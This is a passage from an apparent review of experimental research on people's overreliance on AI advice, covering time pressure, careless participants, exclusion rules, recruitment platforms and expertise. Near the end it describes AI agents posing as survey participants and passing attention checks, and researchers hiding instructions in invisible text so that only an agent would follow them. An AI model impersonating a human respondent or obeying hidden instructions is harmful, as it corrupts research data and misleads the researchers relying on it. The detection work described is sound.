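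Overreliance at this pace may have been a reasonable choice. At 76 seconds per patient, a participant treats about 16 patients in 20 minutes and scores about 12 points. At 41 seconds, the same participant treats about 29 and scores about 22, but also loses about twice as many points to errors. A hospital with a long queue might prefer the faster doctor, unless the errors were serious.

In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a clock. Overreliance on advice that came with the question rose only from 51% to 56% with the clock, which could be due to chance. People who had worked against the clock kept up the faster pace after it disappeared, so experiments that test the same people with and without a limit may underestimate its effect. Crowdworkers may also bring a habit of hurrying from other jobs into studies without a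 time limit, although nobody has shown this directly.

Limiting people's time can also make them rely less on the AI. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time for looking at a case from the time for the final decision after the advice. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of having more or less time to look at the case first depended on the task.

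Both results make sense if hurried people settle for whatever answer is already available. People who see the AI's advice with the question can finish fastest by accepting it, while people who have already answered can finish fastest by keeping their answer, since it takes time to be persuaded to change it.

Giving people less time before they see the AI's answer can have the opposite effect, because it leaves them with a weaker answer of their own. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 Prolific workers saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They judged whether the two photographs showed the same person, then judged again after seeing the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the system's answer improved their accuracy at every time limit, and most at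 the shorter ones.

Participants in this experiment could not check the system's verdict against the photographs, which had already disappeared. Their greater reliance may therefore reflect a poor view of the faces rather than a decision to save time. On average they did worse than the system alone, so more reliance would have helped them. The system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to show much about how often any one person accepts wrong verdicts. An earlier experiment by Hua and colleagues, which used easier faces, found a difference in the same direction, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

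Other researchers have measured checking directly. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave people 5 or 10 seconds per X-ray image and made them uncover it with the mouse, to see how much of it each person inspected before deciding. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search a simulated medical image for target letters. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search study of this kind in which hurried people with a highly reliable aid inspected less of the image, but the aid also partly offset the harm that time pressure did to their performance.

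Relying on an automated aid under time pressure can help or harm, depending on how reliable the aid is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that people searching for targets from a simulated drone depended more on an aid when they had less time. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and harmed them when it was not. Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* re-examines that finding, and its title suggests a less favourable conclusion.

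Some researchers nevertheless treat the effect of time pressure as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of how much people rely on AI tools and tests it on people building web applications, with 20 participants given one hour and 20 given four. The paper argues that a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group, because time pressure is known to increase reliance. This is a weak test, since if the one-hour group does not score higher, the measure could be faulty or the deadline might not have made these participants rely more on AI.

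### Hurried crowdworkers and busy clinicians

The best evidence on specialists under time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

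The experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice about 7% of the time. They did so no more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. They also relied more on the AI under the time limit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports average reliance of 0.49 without the limit and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts' confidence hardly changed.

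The scale exaggerates reliance because it does not account for the direction in which an estimate moves. Suppose an expert first estimates 40% and the AI estimates 60%. If the expert ignores the AI and estimates 35% two weeks later, the formula divides the change of 5 by the sum of 5 and the remaining distance of 25, giving a reliance of 0.17. Time limits may make estimates more erratic and so raise the score even if the AI has no more influence. Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model that estimates the influence of the AI's advice separately. In this model, too, the advice had more influence under the time limit, though the experts' own first estimates still had slightly more influence than the advice.

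The pathologists and the crowdworkers who treated aliens both relied more on the AI when time was short, and for both groups, checking carefully takes time they could use for something else. Hurried crowdworkers may therefore represent busy clinicians better than volunteers with unlimited time do. But the situations of crowdworkers and clinicians still differ in several ways.

The time a clinician saves goes to other patients. A pathologist with 60 cases and four hours has four minutes per case. A 40-second check on every case would take 40 minutes, enough for ten cases. Whether the checks are worth it depends on how many errors they catch and how much the delay harms those ten patients. A crowdworker who skips a check gains money or free time, which benefits nobody else.

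Clinicians can also check AI advice in their own field faster than novices can. If a check takes a novice 40 seconds and an expert 5, its cost at $9 an hour is 10 cents for the novice and just over 1 cent for the expert. A time limit that forces a novice to accept the advice may still leave the expert enough time to question it. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

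Workload also differs from a countdown because clinicians can often spend two minutes on an easy case and ten on a hard one, or ask a colleague, while the clocks in these experiments give every case the same time. Hua and colleagues mention a reported target of 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger at passport control, whereas people without a time limit usually match two faces in 5 or 6 seconds. An officer may therefore have enough time to look at the faces, but has to fit other duties into the same period. None of these experiments reproduced the fatigue and interruptions of work shifts, which last hours rather than 20 minutes.

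Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether experts and crowdworkers respond alike to time pressure, but their experiment gives a reason to include it when comparing designs. Without time pressure, overreliance did not reliably differ between showing the advice with the question and showing it after a first answer. Under time pressure, people accepted 59% of bad recommendations when the advice came with the question and 44% when it came after a first answer. An emergency department that relied on the untimed comparison would conclude that it could show the advice at either point.

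## Careless and minimal-effort answers

People who hurry through a study to earn more per hour are satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the term for decisions in general, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in 1991. According to Krosnick, some people think about a question incompletely and others not at all. Both may pick the first reasonable option or agree with whatever the question asserts. In an experiment on AI advice, agreeing means accepting the AI's recommendation.

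Satisficing means putting little effort into the study, while overreliance means accepting wrong advice. A participant can examine every case carefully and still believe a bad argument, as some of the fact-checkers probably did. Another can click at random without reading the advice. Satisficing and overreliance overlap when participants accept every recommendation because they want to finish. These participants do overrely, but their behaviour reflects their lack of interest in the study more than their trust in AI.

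### How careless answers look in the data

Suppose participants answer yes-or-no questions, see the AI system's advice and then answer again. Someone who ignores the questions can take several shortcuts, and each affects the measures of reliance differently.

| Shortcut | Overreliance rate | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then accept every recommendation | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess, then keep the guess | 50% | 0% | 100% |
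| Guess both times | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Careless participants can appear to trust the AI blindly if they guess and then accept all its advice, or to be independent if they keep every guess. Like hurried participants, they may switch from accepting the advice to keeping their guesses when a study asks them to answer before seeing it. This would reduce measured overreliance without making anyone more careful.

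Trials without advice can help separate carelessness from deference to the AI. Someone who gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right alone, but accepts most wrong advice, can do the task and is deferring to the AI. Someone who gets only half of them right alone may be guessing. The test is rough, since a guesser has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

Swaroop and colleagues had a separate group treat imaginary aliens without AI. In the first experiment, with no time pressure, this group took 63 seconds per patient, while people who saw the advice with the question took 48 seconds. Most people were evidently working, and the advice saved them some time. But comparing separate groups shows only how diligent people are on average, so it cannot identify who stopped trying once they had advice.

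When questions are very hard, accuracy without advice can't distinguish careless participants from careful ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used two-option questions on which students had scored 47% in a trial run, slightly worse than guessing. They therefore mixed in three easy questions that looked similar, such as how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry".

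The effect of feedback also suggests that most participants were paying attention. Participants in these experiments discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. When they learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, they followed a chatbot with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Careless participants would have treated both chatbots alike even with feedback. Those who got no feedback seem to have followed the bad chatbot because they could not tell that it was bad.

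### How much careless answers distort the results

Let *t* be the overreliance rate among attentive participants, *c* the share of participants who are careless, and *q* the rate at which careless participants accept wrong advice. The study then reports

measured rate = (1 − *c*) × *t* + *c* × *q*.

Suppose attentive people accept 30% of wrong recommendations with one interface and 20% with another, and 15% of participants in each group are careless. The table also includes participants who secretly consult a better chatbot and so reject 95% of the wrong recommendations.

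| What the 15% do | Measured rate, true rate 30% | Measured rate, true rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Answer a two-way choice at random | 33.0% | 24.5% |
| Answer a four-way choice at random | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| Consult a better chatbot | 26.3% | 17.8% |

A true rate of 30% can appear as anything from 26.3% to 40.5%. Random answers pull the measured rate towards 50% in a two-way choice, so a true rate of 60% would appear as 58.5%. The measured difference between the interfaces is 8.5 points in every row, instead of the true 10, because only 85% of participants respond to the change of interface. To detect the smaller difference equally reliably, a study needs about 38% more participants (1 / 0.85² ≈ 1.38).

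The difference shrinks in this predictable way only if both groups have the same share of careless people. Suppose attentive people accept 30% of wrong advice with either interface, but 10% of one group and 20% of the other accept everything. The measured rates are then 37% and 44%. If the second interface bored people into carelessness, the gap is a real effect of the interface, though perhaps only on people who were already inclined to skip the work. If the second group was more careless because it signed up at a worse time of day, the gap is an error.

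### Attention checks, comprehension checks and speed cut-offs

Researchers try to remove careless participants with several kinds of rule. Attention checks tell participants which answer to give. Comprehension checks test whether they understood the instructions, such as how the bonus works, and people can fail these through confusion as well as carelessness. Speed cut-offs remove participants who answer implausibly fast, and pattern rules remove those who keep giving the same answer.

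The rules vary a good deal between studies of AI advice:

- Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of 140 students in their first experiment. Fourteen had failed an easy question, two had averaged under five seconds per question before they saw any advice, and one had admitted to using outside sources.
- *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), on advice from several AI systems at once, excluded people who failed all three attention checks, but only if they were also among the fastest 5%. It also excluded people who mechanically chose the same option.
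- *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports 493 recruits, of whom 373 remained. Failing to set a slider to a given position excluded 66 people, and failing to recall the AI model's accuracy after the task excluded another 52. Two more had given more than three identical answers in a row.

How well some of these rules work depends heavily on the task. When twenty yes-or-no questions are in random order, the correct answers include four identical ones in a row about three-quarters of the time, so a rule against such runs would exclude careful people. The accusatory-judgments study also looked for people who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average and found none, but such a rule sometimes cannot exclude anyone. In *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), people without advice took 4.6 seconds per decision on average, with a standard deviation of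 3.3, so the cut-off would have been about minus two seconds. A five-second cut-off would have removed many ordinary decisions.

A more serious problem is that participants who strongly trust an AI system may also accept its advice quickly. Suppose that 15 of 100 participants do not care about the study and accept everything within seconds. Another ten accept everything just as fast because they are convinced that the AI knows better, and the remaining 75 consider each case and accept 20% of the wrong advice. Among the 85 people who take the study seriously, the overreliance rate is 29%. Without exclusions, the measured rate is 40%, but a speed cut-off that removes all 25 fast accepters lowers it to 20%. The cut-off replaces an overestimate of eleven points with an underestimate of nine, because it also removes the ten serious participants who overrely most.

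Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, ran into this problem with 283 Prolific workers. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion. Later in the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations telling people to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction.

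These people's first choices, made before they saw any advice, were about as accurate when they took under two seconds (65.4%) as when they took more than twenty (64.6%). This is some evidence of care, although by the usual logic most of them were careless. Final choices were slightly more accurate when people made them fast, but this is weaker evidence, because accepting every suggestion would have given 73% accuracy.

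The hidden instruction was a poor test of effort because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that did not. Skipping the explanation for an answer they already held was a sensible way to save time, and excluding those who did so would have removed most of the sample.

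### Exclusions made after the advice

Excluding people who fail checks made after they have seen the AI can bias a comparison if the AI or its interface affects who fails. Methodologists call this post-treatment bias.

Suppose two interfaces have the same effect. Each is tested on a group of 80 patient people, who accept 20% of wrong advice, and 20 impatient people, who accept 80%, so the true rate of accepting wrong advice is 32% in both groups. One interface has short explanations, and five of the impatient people fail an attention check at the end. The other has long, tedious explanations, and 15 of the impatient people fail.

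| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Patient people kept | 80 | 80 |
| Impatient people kept | 15 | 5 |
| Overreliance rate, everyone | 32% | 32% |
| Overreliance rate after exclusions | 29.5% | 23.5% |

The researchers would conclude that long explanations reduce overreliance by six percentage points, when the explanations had only caused impatient people to be left out of the analysis.

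Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that such bias can go in any direction and be of any size. A larger sample does not remove it. They examined 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 and found that about a quarter dropped cases or analysed subsets based on criteria that the treatment could have affected.

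In experiments on overreliance, the riskiest checks are those about the AI itself. People who watched the AI more closely probably remember its accuracy better, and they may also have relied on it differently. Dropout raises the same problem. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots that ended by testing whether people would accept impossible suggestions, reports results only for the 992 participants who completed all five sessions, out of about 1,147 who began the first. If personalisation affected who came back, the final groups would differ in their participants as well as their chatbots.

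Jones and colleagues avoided the bias for two of their criteria by measuring attention and speed before participants saw any advice. But measuring something before the treatment can change how people respond to it, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, a trick question at the start may make participants suspicious of the AI's first recommendation.

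### Whether long sessions provoke overreliance

People who passed the early checks can also become careless later in a study, when they get tired. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) that long series of tasks cause some of the observed overreliance. Earlier experiments had often given people 20 to 50 cases in a row.

Researchers asked participants to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, after showing them a prediction from a simple AI model. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the AI was wrong once in each block. The blocks appeared in random order, so the researchers could track overreliance over time without confusing it with differences in difficulty between blocks. Some participants did everything in one session, while others received one block at a time through WhatsApp,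 at least an hour apart. Half of each group also saw explanations.

Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in the single session, or 13 points from the first block to the last. The time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10, according to the paper's regression. Everyone in the analysis had passed the attention checks, so the checks did not prevent this decline.

The short sessions did not solve the problem. Participants in that group overrelied more on average, though a comparison of individual participants found no reliable difference. A regression did find one, but it treated the ten block averages in each group as separate observations, even though the same dozen or so people produced all ten. Overreliance fell slightly over time in the short sessions without explanations, but with 47 people across four groups, this could easily be noise. Participants also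 complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been as tiresome as the long one.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues note that people might trust an AI more as they get used to it, in which case the overreliance seen in long studies would be a real problem and not a product of the studies' length. The results of Jones and colleagues are slight evidence against this explanation, since their participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the start and did not grow more trusting of the helpful ones. However, they had only five conversations, so they would not have become as bored as people judging 50 biographies. Even if fatigue is the cause, the result may still apply to jobs such as luggage screening, where people also judge long series of similar cases.

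### Differences between recruitment platforms

The share of careless participants depends partly on where researchers recruit. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and work slowly enough to read the questions than people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a university's student pool. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) reports a similar ranking. Its participants passed an average of 2.79 out of three attention checks on Prolific, 2.36 on Qualtrics and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk.

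In a reliance study, a difference in the share of careless participants can look like a difference in trust. If attentive people on two platforms accept 30% of wrong advice, but 5% of participants on one platform and 25% on the other accept all advice, the measured rates of accepting wrong advice are 33.5% and 47.5%. Comparing crowdworkers with students carries the same risk, even if the two groups are equally skilled.

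### Participants who use their own chatbot

Participants can also save effort by asking ChatGPT or another language model for the answers. Estimates of how many do so vary enormously, partly because researchers count different things. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, but people copy and paste for many reasons. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) used a stricter standard, flagging people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using a language model. They flagged 8% of participants in a five-minute survey on Prolific, against 84% on Mechanical Turk.

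The most direct evidence suggests that the practice is much rarer across online studies as a whole. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of these submissions, and just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the affected ones. The histories do not cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, so the true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which should make their rate higher than that of Prolific workers in general.

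If 1% of participants consulted a better chatbot, the effect on a reliance study would be negligible. Where attentive participants accept 30% of wrong advice, the measured rate would fall by a quarter of a point. If 10% of participants consulted the chatbot, it would fall to 27.5%. This lowers the measured rate, whereas people who accept everything raise it, but these participants still rely heavily on an AI system that the researchers did not supply and cannot see. In designs that ask for a first answer, that answer may come from the chatbot too, and RSR would then partly measure how often people prefer one AI system to another. Chatbot use would also inflate the performance of a control group that is supposed to work without AI.

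Reliance studies may be more vulnerable to participants using chatbots than the average online study. Their tasks usually have right answers, which a chatbot can supply, and Sehgal and colleagues found that participants were more likely to use ChatGPT in longer and better-paid studies. An accuracy bonus could therefore reduce measured overreliance by encouraging people to look up answers, though nobody has tested this in an overreliance experiment.

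The usual defences are also weak. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the kind of data that reliance experiments collect. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions had clearly prohibited AI. Speed cut-offs do not help either, since Xu and Malkin found that suspected users took longer than other participants (a median of about ten minutes against six), although the difference could be due to chance. Comprehension checks worked better than expected. Only 67% of suspected users passed one, against 91% of other participants, probably because people who delegated the writing clicked through the multiple-choice questions.

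Asking participants not to use AI may be the easiest remedy. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 people on Prolific and flagged none of them for AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, since 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

### AI agents posing as participants

An AI agent that controls a web browser can complete a whole study without human help. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed his attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. This distinction is sound, although they have an interest in the matter, since one of them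 works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two large comparisons in 2026 looked for such agents. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms. The detected responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were several times larger than the effect of agents. Some of the researchers work for Prolific, which did well in the comparison.

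In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests that 2.4% of people failed when they took the survey in person. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. These rates are higher than those of Gordon and colleagues, at least partly because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can also fail these tests. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many older reliance experiments used it.

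Only an agent whose designer knew all the tests escaped detection every time, and each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues cite this cost as a reason to think such agents are rare. That argument is weaker for overreliance experiments that pay much more. At $6.23 a run, an agent would have made a profit on Almog's $10 image-sorting job, though freelancers there had more at stake than one payment.

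If agents entered a reliance study, the overreliance rate would partly reflect how one AI system responds to another's advice, which might be higher or lower than the human rate. The usual checks would be poor at detecting agents, because instructions hidden in a text catch people who skim, and an agent reads every word. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that language-model agents scored at least as well as the average person on nearly every measure of data quality. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues therefore hid an instruction in transparent text that people cannot see, so that only an agent would follow it.

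## Crowdworkers, students and professionals as participants

Even attentive participants can differ from the people who will use an AI aid at work, and the usual labels describe the differences poorly. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis grouped all non-novices as "domain/AI users", a category that would include both a cardiologist who has never used an AI system and a programmer who knows nothing about hearts. The label "students" is just as broad. Skitka's participants were undergraduates meeting a course requirement, whereas *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a web application with a chatbot.

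### Four kinds of expertise

At least four things go by the name of expertise, and a person can have any of them without the others:

- Skill at the task is the ability to get cases of this kind right without help.
- Knowledge of the domain is a broader understanding of the subject. An emergency physician knows a great deal of medicine but may be only moderately good at reading chest X-rays.
- A professional role brings duties, a caseload, colleagues and a licence to lose. A retired radiologist keeps the skill but not the role.
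- Experience with the aid is knowledge of how a particular AI system behaves and where it tends to fail.

Each can change a different part of the acceptance threshold, P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

| Kind of expertise | Chance of being right alone (P_H) | Effort cost (λ) | Stakes (γ + β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | Higher | Lower, because solving and checking are faster | No direct effect |
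| Knowledge of the domain | Higher if the knowledge bears on the case | Lower if it helps people check an explanation | The consequences of an error are clearer |
| Professional role | No direct effect | Higher, because each minute is worth more | Higher, through duties and accountability |
| Experience with the aid | No direct effect | Lower, because people can check only where errors are likely | No direct effect |

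Professionals may need less time than crowdworkers to check an AI's advice, but their time can cost more. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) paid radiologists about $10 for each patient whose chest X-ray they read. The radiologists took 2.8 minutes on average, so their time cost about $3.60 a minute. At that rate, a five-second check would cost 30 cents, three times the 10 cents for a 40-second check by a crowdworker whose time is worth $9 an hour.

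Experience with an aid mainly changes people's estimate of its accuracy, P_AI, and that estimate can be too low or too high. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a mammography study with a simulated AI, separately recorded how recently each radiologist had classified mammograms and how recently they had used computer aids. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software, which could make them distrust any AI.

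*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial designed to measure how far physicians with AI training defer to ChatGPT-4o when making diagnoses. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians could choose whether to use the model, and the trial compared erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. Because all the physicians had AI training, the trial can show how much wrong advice harms their diagnoses but not whether the training protects them.

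### The argument that crowdworkers are not judges

The best-known objection to using crowdworkers in place of professionals comes from Lurie and Mulligan (2020), in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*. It concerns risk assessments, which are scores that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. US courts use them to support decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. In many experiments, crowdworkers read a few sentences about a case, see a risk score and decide what should happen. The objection to treating their decisions as evidence about judges has four steps:

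1. The experiments aim to show how risk scores affect decisions in the criminal justice system.
2. They often reproduce the scores with some care, but replace judges with people who lack a judge's education, training, professional identity and place in an organisation.
3. These characteristics shape how judges use risk scores.
4. Crowdworkers' decisions are therefore poor evidence of what judges will do.

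The second step is hard to dispute. The first is true of some experiments, but others use a court case only as a convenient example of a decision under uncertainty, and the objection is weaker against those.

For the third step, Lurie and Mulligan cite earlier research which found that professionals follow advice less than other people do, especially advice from machines. They also cite Christin, who observed courts and found that judges resisted risk tools because they thought the tools missed professional judgement and were wary of opaque commercial products. Stevenson and Doleac, whom they cite as well, found that judges consistently gave lighter sentences to defendants aged 23 and under, although the risk assessments treat youth as a strong predictor of rearrest.

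The finding about young defendants is the most damaging because it suggests that judges have a goal that the experiments leave out. If judges only followed advice less often than crowdworkers, the experiments would give the wrong level of reliance but might still rank two designs correctly. But a judge might release a 20-year-old whom a risk score rates as high risk because the judge thinks young people deserve a second chance. If the defendant is arrested again, a researcher who scores decisions by their accuracy will count this as underreliance, even though the judge may have believed the score completely.

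Lurie and Mulligan call this mistake an example of the "framing trap", a term from earlier work for studying a technical system without the social system around it. Judges or the public may want other things from a court more than better predictions of rearrest, and the data behind the scores may reflect heavier policing of some groups.

They also have an ethical concern. Using crowdworkers makes research faster and cheaper, but defendants bear the risk if policymakers act on the results. They compare this to testing drugs only on men because testing them on women was more complicated. Doctors often have to be paid and persuaded to take part in a study, which makes researchers show that the work is useful to the profession.

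Another piece of their evidence points to a problem that experiments face whoever takes part. In a 1975 study of bail, Ebbesen and Konecni gave judges short written cases and also analysed how the same judges behaved in court. Factors such as a defendant's criminal record influenced the judges in the written cases, but in court they almost always followed the district attorney's recommendation. Recruiting judges would therefore not have been enough to predict what they do in court, because the experiment would also have had to include the prosecutor.

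### What a shared mechanism can show

A defender of crowdwork experiments can accept all of this and reply that the experiments test mechanisms. Judges and crowdworkers both have limited time and can save effort by accepting a ready-made answer. Lurie and Mulligan accept that judges are prone to cognitive biases, though judges' decisions differ from other people's in ways connected to their training. Even the bail study could be read as an example of this mechanism, since a busy judge who follows the prosecutor's recommendation is relying on an adviser.

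Researchers have long applied this kind of conclusion from one profession to another. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information. The article predicts that the same tendency will cause errors when doctors use language models.

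But the same mechanism may affect groups differently, because its effect depends on people's skill, effort and stakes. Suppose a new interface halves the effort of solving a case, from 2 pence' worth to 1 penny's worth, and the AI's advice on some group of cases is right only 55% of the time. The table applies the acceptance threshold to a crowdworker and to a specialist who is more accurate and has more at stake.

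| | Crowdworker | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right alone | 80% | 90% |
| Difference in value between a right and a wrong answer | 6 pence | 50 pence |
| Threshold with the old interface | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Threshold with the new interface | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Response to the advice | Accepts it with the old interface, rejects it with the new | Rejects it with both |

The mechanism is the same for both, and the new interface does not make bad advice more attractive in either case. Yet an experiment with crowdworkers would find a large improvement, while a hospital that bought the interface for its specialists would see none. The reply therefore best supports claims about the direction of an effect. It offers little support for claims about size, and none where professionals pursue a goal that the participants do not have.

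Crowdworkers can also be the right participants if the eventual users will lack expertise too. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, point out that specialists may be unavailable in remote places or where money for training is short. They asked people to identify uncommon birds with an AI's help, a task that most could not do alone. For such people P_H is very low, so they do best by accepting nearly all the advice from an accurate system. Participants were more willing to agree with the AI when they had helped it reach its recommendation by supplying information about the bird. This result may not extend to specialists, who have a diagnosis of their own to defend.

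### Specialists with different amounts of experience

Experiments in medical imaging have measured the effect of experience on overreliance by giving the same images to less and more experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram that they believed came from a new AI product, although the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

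| Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were about equally accurate with good advice. The very experienced readers resisted bad advice much better than the others, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with it. This is strong evidence that professional skill alone does not prevent overreliance.

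A reader who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong category, so the figures give only an upper limit on how often readers accepted wrong suggestions, which is 54.5% for the very experienced readers. The figures also do not separate skill from deference, because that would require knowing how each group rated the same mammograms unaided.

The high rate of staged errors also makes experience look more important for overall accuracy than it might be in a clinic. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the figures imply an accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced ones. If only 5% were wrong and readers responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, accuracy would be about 77% and 80%. In practice, both groups might also become less watchful if errors were rarer.

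In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with an AI's findings and once without. The readings without AI make it possible to separate readers' skill from their deference to the AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, and the table shows how often readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion on the scans with false alarms.

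| Readers | Without AI | With a false alarm from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the three groups gave the right rating about equally often, so unaided accuracy on these scans cannot explain any difference in how they responded to false alarms. If no reader switched from a wrong rating to the right one after a false alarm, the inexperienced readers kept 37% of their right ratings, the moderately experienced readers 78%, and the very experienced readers all of them. These shares correspond to relative self-reliance (RSR), though the real values could be somewhat lower if some readers did switch from wrong to right.

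The nine readers were split into three groups with 30 ratings each, so each group probably had only three people, who each saw ten false alarms. The result for very experienced readers may therefore reflect three unusually sceptical doctors. Still, it agrees with the mammography experiment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. The review cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy fell below its unaided level when the AI's advice was wrong.

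A common way of scoring automation bias can exaggerate the effect of inexperience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with radiology residents, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Like the plain overreliance rate, this rule also counts mistakes that residents would have made without the AI, and less skilled residents make more of those.

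### Physicians reading X-rays outside their specialty

Junior and senior radiologists differ in both skill and experience. Comparing radiologists with other physicians comes closer to separating skill at a task from knowledge of the domain. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave eight chest X-rays to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where to look.

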